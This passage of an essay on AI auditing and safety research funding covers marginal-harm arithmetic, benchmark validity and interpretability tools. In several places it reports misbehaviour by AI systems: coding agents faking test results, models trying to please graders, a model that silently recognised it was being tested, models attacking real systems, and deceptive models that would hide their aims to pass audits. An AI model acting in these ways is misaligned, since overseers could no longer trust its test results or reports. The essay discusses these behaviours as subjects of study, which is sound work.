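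## What functionality-first auditing would change in research priorities

If hospitals, agencies and AI companies ran such audits routinely, research funders would know much more about how often systems fail and why. Funders should then divide their money according to how much harm one more researcher would prevent, which depends on how much harm a problem causes, how many people already work on it and how much progress they can make. So even if malfunction caused three-quarters of the harm, it should not necessarily get three-quarters of the budget.

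### What one more researcher would prevent

Suppose that each time the number of people working on a problem doubles, they prevent the same additional amount of harm. The first few people then achieve far more than later ones, and

harm the next person prevents ≈ c × H ÷ n

Here H is the yearly harm at stake, n is the number of people already working on the problem, and c is how easily research reduces the harm. If c is 0.1, each doubling of n prevents about 7% of H.

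The figures below are fictional. In both cases, malfunctions do three times as much harm as wrong objectives, and c is 0.1. Only the number of people working on malfunctions changes.

| Case | Problem | Yearly harm | People already working on it | Harm the next person prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | Malfunctions | $900 million | 9,000 | $10,000 |
| Crowded | Wrong objectives | $300 million | 300 | $100,000 |
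| Neglected | Malfunctions | $900 million | 90 | $1,000,000 |
| Neglected | Wrong objectives | $300 million | 300 | $100,000 |

When malfunctions annoy paying customers, companies already employ thousands of engineers to fix them, so the next grant should go to research on wrong objectives. But when malfunctions hurt people such as benefit claimants, hardly anyone works on them, and the next grant should fund that work instead.

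If c is the same for both problems, the best split under this rule is three people on malfunctions for every one on wrong objectives, which matches their shares of the harm. So research effort should be divided in proportion to harm only if both problems respond equally well to research and the count includes everyone who works on them, product engineers as well as safety researchers.

Many people already work on fixing some kinds of malfunction, while other kinds are neglected. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls general capabilities "obviously not neglected" and advises safety researchers to improve safety relative to capability. That advice is sensible for a coding agent's ordinary bugs, which are in the first group, but it doesn't apply to a benefits agency's old software.

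### Which research areas would gain

Nobody has measured n or c for the areas below, so these verdicts are judgements.

| Research area | Effect of functionality-first audits | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of evaluations | Raise | A test of the wrong thing makes the whole audit useless |
| Reliability over long tasks | Raise, mainly for independent testing | Developers already pay for most improvements |
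| Uncertainty estimates | Raise | Staff need to know which outputs to check |
| Monitoring after release | Raise | Tests before release miss rare faults and changed conditions |
| Cause-finding in incident reports | Raise | The right repair depends on the cause |
| Reward hacking | Leave | Audits would supply more cases, but developers already have reason to study them |
| Interpretability | Leave the total, but favour diagnosis | It can help to separate a misreading from a bad aim |
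| Deceptive or power-seeking models | Leave | An audit can't show how much of this work the world needs |

Research on validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, most deserves more funding. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order. Benchmarks of a capability such as reasoning generally did, but among benchmarks of bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, the correlation between rankings was often close to zero or negative.

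The bias benchmark BBQ tells a model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct response is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" out of prejudice, or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ followed their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Recent commercial releases often report BBQ accuracy and no other measure of bias, so a company could appear to have reduced bias when its model had only become better at reasoning. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations don't prove a benchmark is bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several things.

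Many benchmark results also come without error bars. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of those benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a buyer can't tell whether a two-point lead is real.

A model's estimate of its own uncertainty matters just as much. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help an employee who has time to check only a third of the answers decide which ones to check. For that, the model would have to report lower confidence on its wrong answers than on its right ones, an ability researchers call discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues found more consistent progress on calibration than on discrimination, so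 extra research on discrimination would probably help more.

For long tasks, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends judging each step an agent takes as well as the final result. Developers have a commercial reason to help agents finish long jobs, but less reason to look for the rare irreversible mistake that harms a stranger, so safety funders should concentrate on testing for such mistakes.

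Tests before release can't cover everything, and outsiders see little of what happens afterwards. Strauss and colleagues recommend that companies give outside researchers more access to data from systems in use. Researchers could then search thousands of conversations for patterns that no single user would report, which would help with slow harms as well as faults.

Finding the causes of failures more reliably would make such data more useful. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that normally gives good advice based on a customer's past orders. When too many requests hit the order system at once, the agent can't access those orders and gives generic advice instead. Research on the agent's goals would not fix this. By contrast, if an agent has a badly chosen reward, they suggest redesigning the reward or explaining the task better. Recording the cause can therefore help both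 product engineers and alignment researchers.

Functional audits would probably find more reward hacking, because they compare an agent's score with the work it did. That is not a strong reason to increase safety funding, since customers soon complain about a coding agent that fakes its test results. Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3 address a harder question, why training makes some models try to please their grader, and functional audits give no reason to cut that work.

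Nor should funders cut research on deception if audits find few deceptive models, since a model that hid its aims would try to pass.

Money for the five areas marked "raise" could best come from research whose main result is a higher score on tests that improve with capability anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for each of several dozen models and compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which measures how well a chatbot's replies match human preferences, while capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. A researcher who raises a model's MT-Bench score may therefore add little to what a bigger model would have achieved. Desai and colleagues found in 2026 that rankings on ethics benchmarks still followed capability closely.

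### Work that serves both aims

Some interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, would help with malfunctions and wrong objectives alike. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term project of fully explaining neural networks. It now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

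Lindsey gives two reasons that bear on audits. First, models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning will miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Second, Anthropic needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real systems, and those investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. That thinking also distinguishes an agent that misread its situation from one that understood it and carried on.

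*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool for answering that question. The tool starts as two copies of a model. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activity.

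Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't write this down. That matters to alignment researchers and to auditors who care only about function, since both rely on test results to predict how a model will behave in use.

The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The tools also require access to a model's internals, which a hospital or agency that rents a commercial model won't have, and they are useless for a system like MIDAS.

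Both camps would also benefit from knowing which repairs work. For *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 news articles from the three main incident collections and used a language model to extract every response mentioned. They found responses in 6,893 articles and sorted these responses using an MIT scheme drawn from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks.

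About 40% of the labels Popchanovska and colleagues assigned fell outside the original scheme. They added categories for restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial of responsibility, as well as a heading for incident investigations. Many of these responses depend more on managers, judges or regulators than on new techniques, which limits how much any change in research priorities could achieve.

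The study records responses but not their effects, so it can't show what works, despite its title. For example, Air Canada suspended its chatbot after it gave a grieving customer false information about a refund. That presumably stopped the errors, but correcting the chatbot's information might have stopped them too. The study also relied on a language model for its labels, although the researchers checked 300 of the classified texts by hand.

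A good follow-up would track each system for a year or two and record whether the same harm returned after each kind of repair.

### Paying for product quality

Companies profit from reliable products, so grants for reliability research could pay for work they would have done anyway. Ren and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that a safety test should assess a model's potential to cause harm, not its skill. By that standard GPT-5 may be worse than GPT-2, which was too weak to help anyone design a weapon. Making GPT-5 more dependable would not reduce its potential for harm, and might make it more useful to someone designing one.

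Rabanser and colleagues expect reliability testing to speed up the development of better models rather than distract from it. The objectors fear this speedup.

The objection is convincing for much of the engineering that makes products reliable, but less so for independent testing. Epic had a commercial reason to improve its sepsis model, and no safety funder needed to pay for the new version. It had much less reason to commission a study that might expose the first version's weaknesses. Safety money should go to such studies, and to repairs for people who can't switch to another provider.

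A funder could also use Ren and colleagues' method to check whether what a project measures already improves as models become more capable. An agent's consistency might well pass this check, since larger models aren't reliably more consistent. But the check only compares recent models with one another, so it can't show whether an agency will ever replace the software that decides people's benefits. A high correlation with capability therefore shouldn't be enough on its own to rule a project out.

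### Faster deployment

Better reliability could also put stronger systems into riskier jobs sooner. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their errors because a programmer reviews their work. Suppose a company requires a similar review for an agent because the agent fails one job in ten. If researchers cut the failure rate to one in a thousand, the company may let the agent work unsupervised before anyone has tested what it does when a forbidden shortcut is available.

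Auditors can counter this by setting a separate limit for dangerous behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average. They also suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work.

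This reply holds only if someone can enforce the limit. If no one can, research that makes agents more reliable will probably speed up their deployment, and funders should treat that as a downside.

### Losing early work on unseen failures

Funders who want measurable results may stop supporting research on failures that haven't happened yet. Interpretability shows how hard it is to know when to give up on a long-term project. In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic's team announced its change of direction, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the outlook for fully understanding neural networks may be far better than researchers had feared.

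Evidence from an early image model helped persuade many people that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the confusing neurons in that model's later layers mostly to flaws in its design, and says weak research tools made the problem look worse. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, a funder who dropped the long-term work now would do so just as that work was becoming easier.

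Anthropic's team hasn't dropped basic research altogether, since Lindsey still lists the study of how models think and generalise among its priorities. Work on present failures can also prepare researchers for later ones, because it lets them test their tools on cases where they can check the answers.

Even so, audit results can't show how much a funder should spend on failures that no audited system has yet had. It would be safer to set the budget for research on deception and power-seeking separately, based on how severe those failures could be, and use audit results to divide the rest of the funding.

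### Who would do the audits

If laboratories don't audit their own systems, or people don't trust them to, outsiders will need access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations in the company. They would have access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and they would verify safety practices and report incidents. This could solve the problem of missing logs, at least at one company. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become embarrassing, so it would be better if a regulator chose the evaluators and guaranteed their right to publish.

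University researchers can do other parts of the job without anyone's permission. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on H200 chips, which a well-funded university laboratory can afford. They also published their models' answers and scores, so the designer of a new benchmark can compare it with existing ones at relatively low cost.

Neither group is likely to examine the software that a state agency uses to detect fraud. Public auditors could, but they usually do so late. Britain's National Audit Office reported on the voice check for English tests only after the Home Office had begun cancelling visas. To prevent such harm, a public auditor would need the power to require that a system be tested before an agency acts on its results.
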